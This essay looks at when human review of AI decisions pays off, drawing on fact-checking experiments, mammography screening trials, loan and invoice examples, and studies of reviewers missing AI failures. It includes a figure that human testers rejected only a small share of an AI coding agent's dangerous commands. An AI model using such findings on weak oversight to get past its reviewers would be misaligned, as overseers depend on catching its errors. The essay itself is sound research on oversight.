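In July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. They saw GPT-4o's calibrated probability for each one. GPT-4o had no internet access, but participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for every correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning $20.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Which did better depended on GPT-4o's probability. When it was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4o alone. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than GPT-4o alone.

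The researchers used this one curve to predict the accuracy of five ways of dividing the work. They then tested all five in September 2024 with new participants, who made 80,000 judgements. The last column below averages people's time over all statements, including those the AI decided.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
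| AI if confident, otherwise people who don't see it | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| People, who always see the probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People, who see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| People without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. Such predictions are useful because an organisation could never test every possible division of work. By contrast, the method used for the radiologists' loss-time frontier needed data on how people performed both with and without the AI.

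The method's main weakness is its assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This showed most for people without the AI, where the prediction was furthest off. They knew only that 65% of all statements were true, so the researchers predicted that they would do as well as people who saw "65%" from the AI. The people without the AI did slightly better, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also a little easier for people.

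Giving people the final say on every statement was a poor use of their time. Even when they could see the AI's probability, they made about ten more errors per 1,000 statements than the AI alone, and the work took more than 12 hours. Having people judge only the uncertain statements, without seeing the AI's prediction, led to 14 fewer errors than using the AI alone and took about four and a half hours. At $12 an hour, each prevented error cost just under $4.

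Showing people the AI's probability on those uncertain statements raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, and they spent about an hour longer per 1,000 statements. A probability between 33% and 69% is weak evidence of whether a statement is true, so people had little to gain from seeing it.

More elaborate ways of combining the AI's and people's judgments would not have helped much either. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a statistical formula using both the AI's probability and the person's own estimate for every statement could reach 75.3%, about the same as selective automation.

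### What changes with a stronger AI

V(x) describes people, so the researchers could also estimate what would happen with a better AI without running another experiment. They replaced GPT-4o with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and gave it web access. The estimates cover 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, seeing the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
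| Selective automation | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still judge about one statement in seven, but the gain over full automation would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Most of these statements would be close to the border, where people are hardly better than the AI. One additional correct answer takes about 20 reviews with GPT-4o and about 35 with Sol.

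Having people review everything becomes much less efficient as the AI improves. With Sol, people who had the final say on every statement would make 34 more errors per 1,000 statements than the AI alone, and they would also spend time reviewing.

These figures assume that people would respond to a probability from Sol as they did to one from GPT-4o. They may therefore overstate how much people would add. In 2024 people could search the web and the AI could not, so they often had information that it lacked. Sol can read the same pages, so a person's search would add less.

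The answers in the database also contain mistakes. The researchers checked 20 statements that Sol had apparently got wrong and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them. Sol's accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%, which may further weaken the case for giving it human help.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested a more cautious approach, in which AI determines how many people review each case. In standard European breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI was Transpara, a neural network trained to find suspicious areas in mammograms.

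The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists saw the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on the suspicious areas. They always made the final decision about whether to recall a woman for more tests.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report these results.

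| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |

With the AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with about the same rate of false alarms. The researchers did not measure working time. If a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, the AI would save about 970 hours, which a hospital would have to weigh against its price.

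Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The increase included more in situ cancers (68 with AI, 45 without), which have not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of the extra in situ cases were high-grade, which means they were more likely to become dangerous.

A better test is how many cancers appear after a woman has received a normal result. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, followed women until their next screening or for two years. They found 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out an increase of more than 18%, which is within the 20% limit the researchers had set. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8%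 for standard screening, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from moving radiologists' attention to risky cases and how much from the marks on the images. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it does not measure how much efficiency is lost to human oversight.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, an earlier safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, divided the cancers in the first 39,996 women of the AI group by risk score. This gives some idea of what the remaining readings achieved.

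| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

If the AI alone had cleared everyone with a score of 1 to 7, it would have saved radiologists about 600 hours and missed six cancers, or roughly one cancer for every 100 hours saved. A health service might reasonably accept or reject that trade-off. If it accepted, it would need another way to deal with women who report a lump, since radiologists took such symptoms into account and the AI analysed only the image. Lång and colleagues kept the final decision with radiologists partly because the legal position of an AI that reads alone was uncertain.

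### A system that defers when it is unsure

Dutch researchers estimated what would happen if an AI decided some mammograms without a radiologist. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes the study, which used 41,469 mammograms taken in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. The researchers chose the cut-offs on half the data and tested them on the other half.

The AI, a neural network, produced a probability of cancer and a separate measure of its uncertainty. Sarah Verboom, who led the study, says the probability is not always a good guide to certainty because such networks tend to be overconfident. If the uncertainty was low, the AI cleared the woman or recalled her. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

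The AI's predictions were certain for 38% of the mammograms, so radiologists had to read only the other 62%. Per 1,000 mammograms, the combined system would have recalled 23.6 women and found 6.6 cancers, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 for standard reading. The uncertainty measure also separated easy cases from hard ones, with an AI AUC of 0.96 for certain predictions and 0.87 for uncertain ones.

About 19% of the recalls would have happened without a radiologist's involvement, and most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Verboom suggests that radiologists could also review the AI's recalls. This would add very little work, because 19% of 23.6 recalls is fewer than five extra mammograms to read per 1,000. Reviewing the mammograms the AI had cleared would eliminate nearly all of the workload savings.

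This was a calculation from old records, so no radiologist worked with the system. The 38% is a share of mammograms, not of reading time, so radiologists would save less than 38% of their time if the uncertain mammograms take longer to read.

### Helping people with the uncertain cases

In the fact-checking experiment, people gained almost nothing from seeing the AI's probability on uncertain statements, but they may gain more from seeing the evidence it found. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common answer.

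The AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%.

That gain amounts to about 30 more correct verdicts. With an average of 5.5 people per sentence and about 25 judgements an hour, the reviewing took roughly 60 hours of work, or two hours per extra correct verdict. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be somewhat smaller on new ones. Other cut-offs below 74% also improved results.

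When people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict, accuracy rose to 91.3%. Adding the AI's verdict and confidence made people over-rely on the AI. This makes sense for cases the AI has handed to people because it is unsure, since its verdict on them is often wrong but the sources it found can still be useful.

The evidence stopped helping people as they gained practice, and the kinds of help that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. An employer would therefore have to keep measuring whether the help works.

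### Asking people about part of a case

People can improve a decision by reviewing only part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) treat human judgement as information that takes resources to collect, and ask which judgements are worth collecting. They break a decision into factors, have an AI assess all of them and have people assess only a few. A final model combines both sets of assessments.

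In the simplest version of their linear model, where the factors are unrelated, the value of asking a person about one factor is

(weight of the factor in the decision)² × uncertainty left after the AI's assessment

The value of asking about a factor is its squared weight times the AI's remaining uncertainty about it, measured as a variance. Suppose a loan decision depends on income with a weight of 0.8 and on the reason for a missed payment with a weight of 0.5. The AI reads income from bank statements almost perfectly, leaving a variance of 0.05, but it can only guess the reason for the missed payment, leaving a variance of 1. Asking the officer about income is worth 0.64 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03, and asking about the missed payment is worth 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The bank should ask about the missed payment, even though income matters more to the decision.

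Tan and colleagues applied the method to about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. A language model rated each paper on ten aspects, and the method chose which aspects also needed a human rating. With 20% to 30% of the human input, the method predicted the final review scores about as well as with all of it, and much better than the language model's ratings alone.

The study treats human ratings as correct, so it measures how little effort it takes to reproduce reviewers' scores but doesn't test whether those scores are right. The saving in time may also be smaller than 70% to 80%, because a reviewer who must judge whether a proof is sound still has to read most of the paper.

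### Errors that nobody reviews

Selective automation does not catch the AI's confident errors. In the Utrecht data, the system would have missed one cancer that radiologists had found in a 52-year-old woman. The AI classified her mammogram as normal with high confidence, so no one would have looked at it. If confident errors are rare but disastrous, a rule that counts all errors equally will automate too many cases. An organisation can correct for this by weighting each kind of error by the harm it causes, but only if it knows that such errors occur.

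Calibration can also drift. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography AI on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, without letting it affect patients' care. The researchers found that the data had shifted, and they had to reset the AI's threshold. A bank could have the same problem if, in a recession, applicants with a predicted default risk of 5% started to default 10% of the time. The AI would go on approving them with the same confidence.

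To notice either problem, people have to check some of the cases that the AI decides alone. Suppose a bank automates 90,000 of 100,000 applications and has officers check a random 5% of them. The 4,500 checks cost €13,500 at €3 each. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, officers should find about 45 errors, or about 90 if the error rate doubles. At the same rates, a bank with only 1,000 applications would check 45 and could expect to find no errors or one, too few to show reliably whether the error rate had changed.

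For loans, these checks show only whether an officer disagrees with the AI. A bank can't observe whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, which is known as the selective labels problem. To find out how often the AI is wrong to refuse people, the bank would also have to lend to a few applicants whom the AI refused.

Reviewers who see only the hard cases may also behave differently from those in the original test. Agarwal and colleagues told participants what share of the uncertain statements was true. Without that information, reviewers may assume the cases they receive are typical. A radiologist used to finding cancer in about one mammogram in 150 could be too slow to suspect it in a group where one woman in 14 has it. Hard cases are also more tiring, and a reviewer who never sees an easy one has fewer chances to learn what normal looks like. The random checks would help a little,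 because they mix some ordinary cases into the reviewer's work.

### When a person must decide every case

The law may forbid the AI from deciding alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does for some loans. Under such a rule, people would have had to decide every statement in the fact-checking experiment. Doing so with the AI's help led to 26 more errors per 1,000 statements than the best form of selective automation and took almost seven hours longer.

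The best remaining design showed people the AI's calibrated probability for every statement. A simpler version, which sorted statements into three groups and showed the average probability for each group (24%, 57% or 81%), worked just as well. Accuracy was 72.5% with the three groups and 72.3% with exact probabilities, compared with 68.9% without the AI.

The shape of V(x) explains why hiding the AI's view would have been a mistake. Suppose 42 of 100 statements are rated 24% likely to be true and the other 58 are rated 81%, so that 57% are true overall. The curve predicts that people would judge 64 correctly if they learned only the overall figure, and about 76 if they saw the separate ratings. Hiding the AI's view can be better where a confident AI makes people stop thinking, or where they count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did. An organisation therefore has to measure the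 curve for its own staff.

Many systems give only yes-or-no recommendations, and giving fewer of them may help. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), online participants each made 25 decisions in a simulated hiring task, with different recommendation algorithms assigned at random. The best algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. People who used it made better decisions than both people without help and the best algorithm alone.

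To build such a system, a company needs records of the mistakes its managers make without help, as well as data on which applicants turned out well. If managers already recognise weak applicants from their references, recommendations about those applicants add nothing. Recommendations are more useful for applicants whom managers tend to misjudge.

An organisation can also vary how much attention each case gets, as the Swedish trial did. A radiologist made a decision on every woman's mammogram, but only 7% needed a second radiologist. Lång and colleagues also expected that seeing the risk score would help radiologists raise fewer false alarms for low-risk women and miss fewer cancers in high-risk women. A bank could give its officers two minutes for applications where the AI is confident and ten where it is not, provided that two minutes is enough for a real decision.

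## What the lost efficiency buys

A bank that gives its officers two minutes for each easy application pays for that time, even if the AI alone would have made fewer errors. In return, it may get benefits that a comparison of average accuracy leaves out. An officer with the final say might catch a rare but disastrous error, make customers more willing to accept a decision, or answer for it when a customer complains. She might also keep her ability to work without the AI.

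### The argument for removing people

The argument for letting the AI decide alone has three premises:

1. The AI makes fewer errors on average than a person who decides with its help.
2. Review takes time, which the organisation has to pay for.
3. Average errors and time are all that matter.

If all three are true, the person only adds errors and expense, and the organisation should let the AI decide.

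One objection to the first premise is that the average comes from past cases. The AI may do worse when conditions change, and the person may have private information, like the social workers who knew the current allegation when the algorithm did not. Supporters of automation can reply that an organisation can keep measuring how the AI and the person each perform on its own recent cases, and that when the AI alone was better than the person alone, teams have on average done worse than the AI. A person can also sometimes use private information without having the final say. An officer who knows that the bank caused a missed payment could correct the record and let the AI recalculate the score. This works only for facts that the model takes as input.

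The second premise is hard to deny, but removing the human reviewer may not save all of her time. For example, someone still has to tell an applicant why the bank refused the loan. The cost of review should therefore include only the extra time it takes. If an officer costs €36 an hour and spends five minutes on a file, including three on a phone call the bank would make anyway, the review costs €1.20 rather than €3.

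Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Opponents object that one disaster can outweigh hundreds of small errors, and that people care about who decides as well as how accurately. A supporter can accept much of this. The average should weight large errors by the full harm they do, and acceptance, accountability and skill count in favour of giving a person the final say if doing so really provides them. The dispute is then largely about evidence. Some people would still insist that nobody should go to prison on a machine's decision, however accurate it is, and measuring errors can't settle that objection.

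### Insurance against rare failures

A person can be worth an average loss in the way that insurance is. Suppose a company's AI approves invoices, and having an accountant check them costs €8 per invoice. This covers her time and the errors she adds, minus the ordinary errors she prevents. Once in 10,000 invoices, the AI approves a fraud that costs €200,000. Checking pays if

failure rate × catch rate × cost of a failure > ordinary oversight cost

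Without the accountant, these frauds cost an average of €20 per invoice (€200,000 ÷ 10,000). Her review costs €8 per invoice, so she has to catch at least 40% of them (€8 ÷ €20) for the company to break even. If she catches 60%, she prevents €12 of losses per invoice and the company gains €4. If she catches 20%, she prevents €4 and the company loses €4.

The break-even catch rate rises as failures become rarer.

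| AI approves a large fraud | Average loss per invoice without checks | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 2,000 invoices | €100 | 8% |
| Once in 10,000 | €20 | 40% |
| Once in 25,000 | €8 | 100% |
| Once in 100,000 | €2 | Checking never pays |

The company may not know which row applies to it. If it handles 10,000 invoices a year and one in 10,000 is fraudulent on average, it has a 37% chance of seeing no fraud in a given year. It may not know the catch rate either, and people tend to be bad at catching rare errors. The paid testers who reviewed Claude Code's commands rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. In this example, that catch rate would be far too low except at the highest failure rate.

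Even a mediocre reviewer can be valuable if failures come in groups. Suppose a faulty update makes the AI approve every duplicate invoice, and 100 duplicates arrive. If the accountant catches 20% of them and has the AI switched off after her first catch, only about four get through. But she has to realise that the system has failed. If she only corrects the duplicates she catches, about 80 get through.

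### Physicians with a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that tested whether physicians notice this kind of failure. Between October 2023 and May 2024, 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations to be correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

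Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy of these initial answers did not fall significantly, so tiredness or harder recordings can't explain much of the decline. Answering first did not help them resist the AI. In the last block, their final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

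The participants provided some protection against the AI's errors, correcting more than half of them when it was always wrong. But they would have been more accurate if they had accepted the AI's answers in the first block and ignored them in the other three, where their accuracy was lower than that of the unaided first answers.

These results can go into the insurance calculation. The participants' final say added about 9 errors per 100 recordings when the AI was working well and prevented 58 when it had failed completely. If all errors are equally serious, the AI would have to be in complete failure about 13% of the time for the participants to prevent as many errors as they added. If it failed only 1% of the time, an error during a failure would have to be almost 15 times as serious as an ordinary one to break even, not counting the cost of anyone's time.

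Only six of the 48 participants later mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly about changes. Their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system. More experience with a system may not correct this. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, report that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

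The researchers propose that hospitals and developers also watch for malfunctions, because they can see patterns across many decisions. Counting overrides would have exposed the malfunction in the last block, but counting how many recordings the AI called abnormal would not, because it made five errors in each direction and the total came out right. The AI was always wrong in that block, so participants' 58% accuracy was also their override rate. In the first block, the rate can't have been above 29%, given how often they and the AI were right. A hospital that tracked overrides would therefore have seen them at least double, even though most participants noticed nothing wrong. It could probably get the same warning with less work by having physicians judge a random sample of recordings.

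The AI's accuracy collapsed within 40 recordings, which probably made the failure easier to notice than many real ones. But participants heard only recordings and never met the patients, whose condition might have revealed the error. More than a third of participants were students, although experience made no difference to the results.

### Whether people accept the decision

An accurate AI is of little use if people refuse to follow it, and giving them some control may make them more willing to do so. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this online in autumn 2021 with 292 people, mostly students in Zurich. Participants used short profiles of US high school students to predict each student's percentile rank in a national maths test. For each set of five profiles, they chose whether to receive predictions from a statistical model or from another person, knowing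 that both were about equally accurate. One group had to submit the predictions unchanged, while the other could adjust them.

The option to adjust the model's predictions raised the share of choices in favour of the model from 66% to 73%, but also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. People changed 63% of the predictions they received. They were slightly less likely to change the worst quarter (60%) than the rest (64%), and they made smaller changes to the worst quarter, so their adjustments did not protect against large errors. They saw the same profiles that the model used, so they had no extra information, and they never learned the right answers.

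Greater uptake brought no benefit in this experiment because people who turned the model down predicted as well as it did. It could be worth the loss of accuracy where those people would predict worse than the model. Suppose they rely on guesses that are off by 30 percentiles on average. The overall error would then be 66% × 17.4 + 34% × 30 = 21.7 percentiles without the option to adjust, and 73% × 18.0 + 27% × 30 = 21.2 with it. The option reduces the overall error if the guesses are off by more than about 24 percentiles on average.

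Customers may also accept advice more readily if a person has the final say over it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues studied this with a large German savings bank in autumn 2021 (*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, 2025). A neural network trained on about a million past personal loans rated the risk of new ones, and 27 bankers saw its ratings before deciding what to recommend to investors. The bankers' recommendations were right 3 percentage points less often than the AI's. That difference could be due to chance, but with so few bankers the true loss could also be larger.

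The researchers then offered ten of the loans to customers in two branches, who each had €100 to invest in each loan and a chance of receiving the real proceeds. Customers decided once alone and again after receiving advice. Some saw the AI's advice, and others saw the advice that bankers with the AI had given most often, presented as coming from one banker using AI. Both sets of advice were right for seven of the ten loans.

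Customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when a banker was involved. For the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time with the banker and 68% without. The effect came mainly from the riskier loans. Involving a banker also raised customers' payoffs by an estimated 45%. That estimate uses logarithms, which give great weight to investments that return little or nothing, so the average gain in euros may be quite different.

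A third group received the bankers' advice without hearing about the AI, and followed it about as often as those who knew the AI was involved. Customers therefore don't seem to have followed the advice because two advisers were checking each other. In a follow-up experiment in 2024, people again followed advice more often when a banker was involved, even though the advice was identical and everyone was told it was right about 70% of the time. Yang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust.

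This kind of acceptance can take little time to provide. The bankers needed about ten minutes for ten loans, and the bank could then give the same advice to any number of customers. But this trust doesn't depend on the quality of the advice. Suppose following correct advice earns a customer €20 and following wrong advice costs her €20. If she follows advice 15.5 percentage points more often, she gains an average of €1.24 per loan when the advice is right 70% of the time, and loses €0.62 when it's right only 40% of the time. Yang and colleagues give a similar warning about unreliable AI.

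A conversational AI may be able to persuade people without a human adviser. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund had significantly less influence. The savings bank's result may therefore apply mainly to systems that only display a recommendation.

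### A person who answers for the decision

A named decision maker gives the person affected someone to talk to. An applicant who is refused a loan can tell the loan officer that the missed payment was the bank's mistake, ask for her reasons and get her to change the decision. If she treats him badly, he knows whom to complain about. The loan officer can explain or change the decision only if she knows the case and has the authority to reverse it.

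A loan officer doesn't necessarily have to review every application before the bank decides. Suppose a bank refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them appeal. If an officer spends 25 minutes on each appeal, the bank pays €450 at €36 an hour, compared with €3,000 for a five-minute review of every application. The GDPR's right to human intervention in some automated decisions works in a similar way. But many people with good grounds for an appeal won't file one, because they don't know the AI made a mistake or don't have time to argue. People who received a loan they can't afford won't appeal either.

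Accountability can also fall on someone who had little control over the outcome. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, adopted a policy on AI in April 2024. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, quotes the policy's recommendation that the physician "should be held accountable for any harms that occur". The Federation also recognises in the policy that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex AI reached its recommendation. Holding the physician accountable gives a harmed patient someone to blame, but it won't correct a fault in the software.

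Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that oversight rules can make this problem worse. He surveyed 41 such policies. His argument runs as follows:

- The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
- The evidence suggests that people can't do this job reliably.
- The rules therefore give a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms.
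- When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can point to the person who was supposed to be in control.

Overseers' working conditions are part of the problem. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) cites Green's remark that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

Prison staff in Catalonia seem to illustrate his point. They agree 96.8% of the time with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether inmates will reoffend, according to figures cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). Yet the tool's positive predictive value is only 18%, so about 18 of every 100 people it flags as likely to reoffend do. These figures don't prove that staff are careless, because the 96.8% may include many easy low-risk cases, and an 18% chance of reoffending may be high compared with that of other inmates. Showing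 that staff should have disagreed more often would require evidence that they could tell which of the people it flagged would reoffend.

### Testing oversight before relying on it

People can sometimes oversee an algorithm well, as the social workers who saw a risk score did. Green's claim that they cannot is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it may describe most of the policies he surveyed. A weak check may also be better than none, but that depends on whether the agency would have used the algorithm without it. If a bad algorithm was approved because the agency promised human oversight, the weak check has done harm.

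Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, rather than simply remove people. The public would review both justifications democratically before an agency could adopt the system. A private bank has no equivalent of this public review, but it can still collect evidence that its oversight works.

It could do so by planting errors, as in the scheme for paying reviewers. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends that executives measure how many known errors their reviewers catch before counting human oversight as a safeguard. The pass mark is the break-even catch rate, which in the invoice example is 40% of the large frauds. If the accountant catches 58 of 100 planted ones, her true rate is probably between 48% and 68%, so she passes. If she catches 20, the company should change her working conditions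 or stop relying on her to catch fraud.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system. He reports that in his own research, people came to rely more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. A test on the first day of training would probably give too favourable a result.

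Tests with planted errors cover only the failures someone has thought of. An accountant might catch every forged invoice in the test and still miss a new kind of fraud. A good result is therefore stronger evidence that a reviewer will catch familiar errors than that they will catch unexpected ones, which are why many people want a human in charge.

### Staying able to take over

A catch rate can also fall over the years if people lose the skill they need to judge the AI. If the accountant's rate fell from 60% to 30%, checking would go from saving €4 per invoice to losing €2. Keeping the final say might preserve her skill, since she would still make decisions every day.

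The little evidence available suggests that it may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that had directly measured whether clinicians lose skill after using AI. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in 2021 and 2022, during the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI that points out possible growths on the screen. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 procedures afterwards.

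That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 (confidence interval 16 to 105). The doctors still carried out every colonoscopy and decided what to remove, so if the AI did cause the decline, having the final say did not protect them from it. But the study did not assign procedures at random, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue or whether the skill would come back with practice.

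Professional bodies are worried anyway. The British Society of Echocardiography's statement *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (2026) warns that people who don't have to stay involved may rely on AI too much and make more errors than those who intervene regularly. The European Society for Organ Transplantation adds in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (2026) that clinicians who rely on AI too early in their careers may never acquire the skill, and recommends periodic practice with the AI switched off. Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026), in *Chest auscultation*, suggest that doctors compare what they hear through the stethoscope with the AI's interpretation. Schlicker and colleagues think that committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may also preserve skill, although it takes more time and did not improve decisions in their experiment. It is not yet clear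 which of these proposals work.

Practising without the AI on real cases can be expensive. Suppose a loan officer is right in 88% of cases with the AI and 80% without it, and takes two minutes per case with it and five without. If she decides 50 of every 1,000 applications alone, she makes four more errors than she would with the AI. At €500 each, they cost €2,000, and her extra time costs another €90. Practising on 50 old files with known outcomes would take about four hours and cost €150. Her mistakes on those files would harm nobody, and she would learn from them. The bank would also find out whether her judgement was getting worse.

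If the AI failed, even skilled officers could not keep up with all the applications it used to handle, so the bank would also need extra staff or a plan for deciding which applicants can wait.
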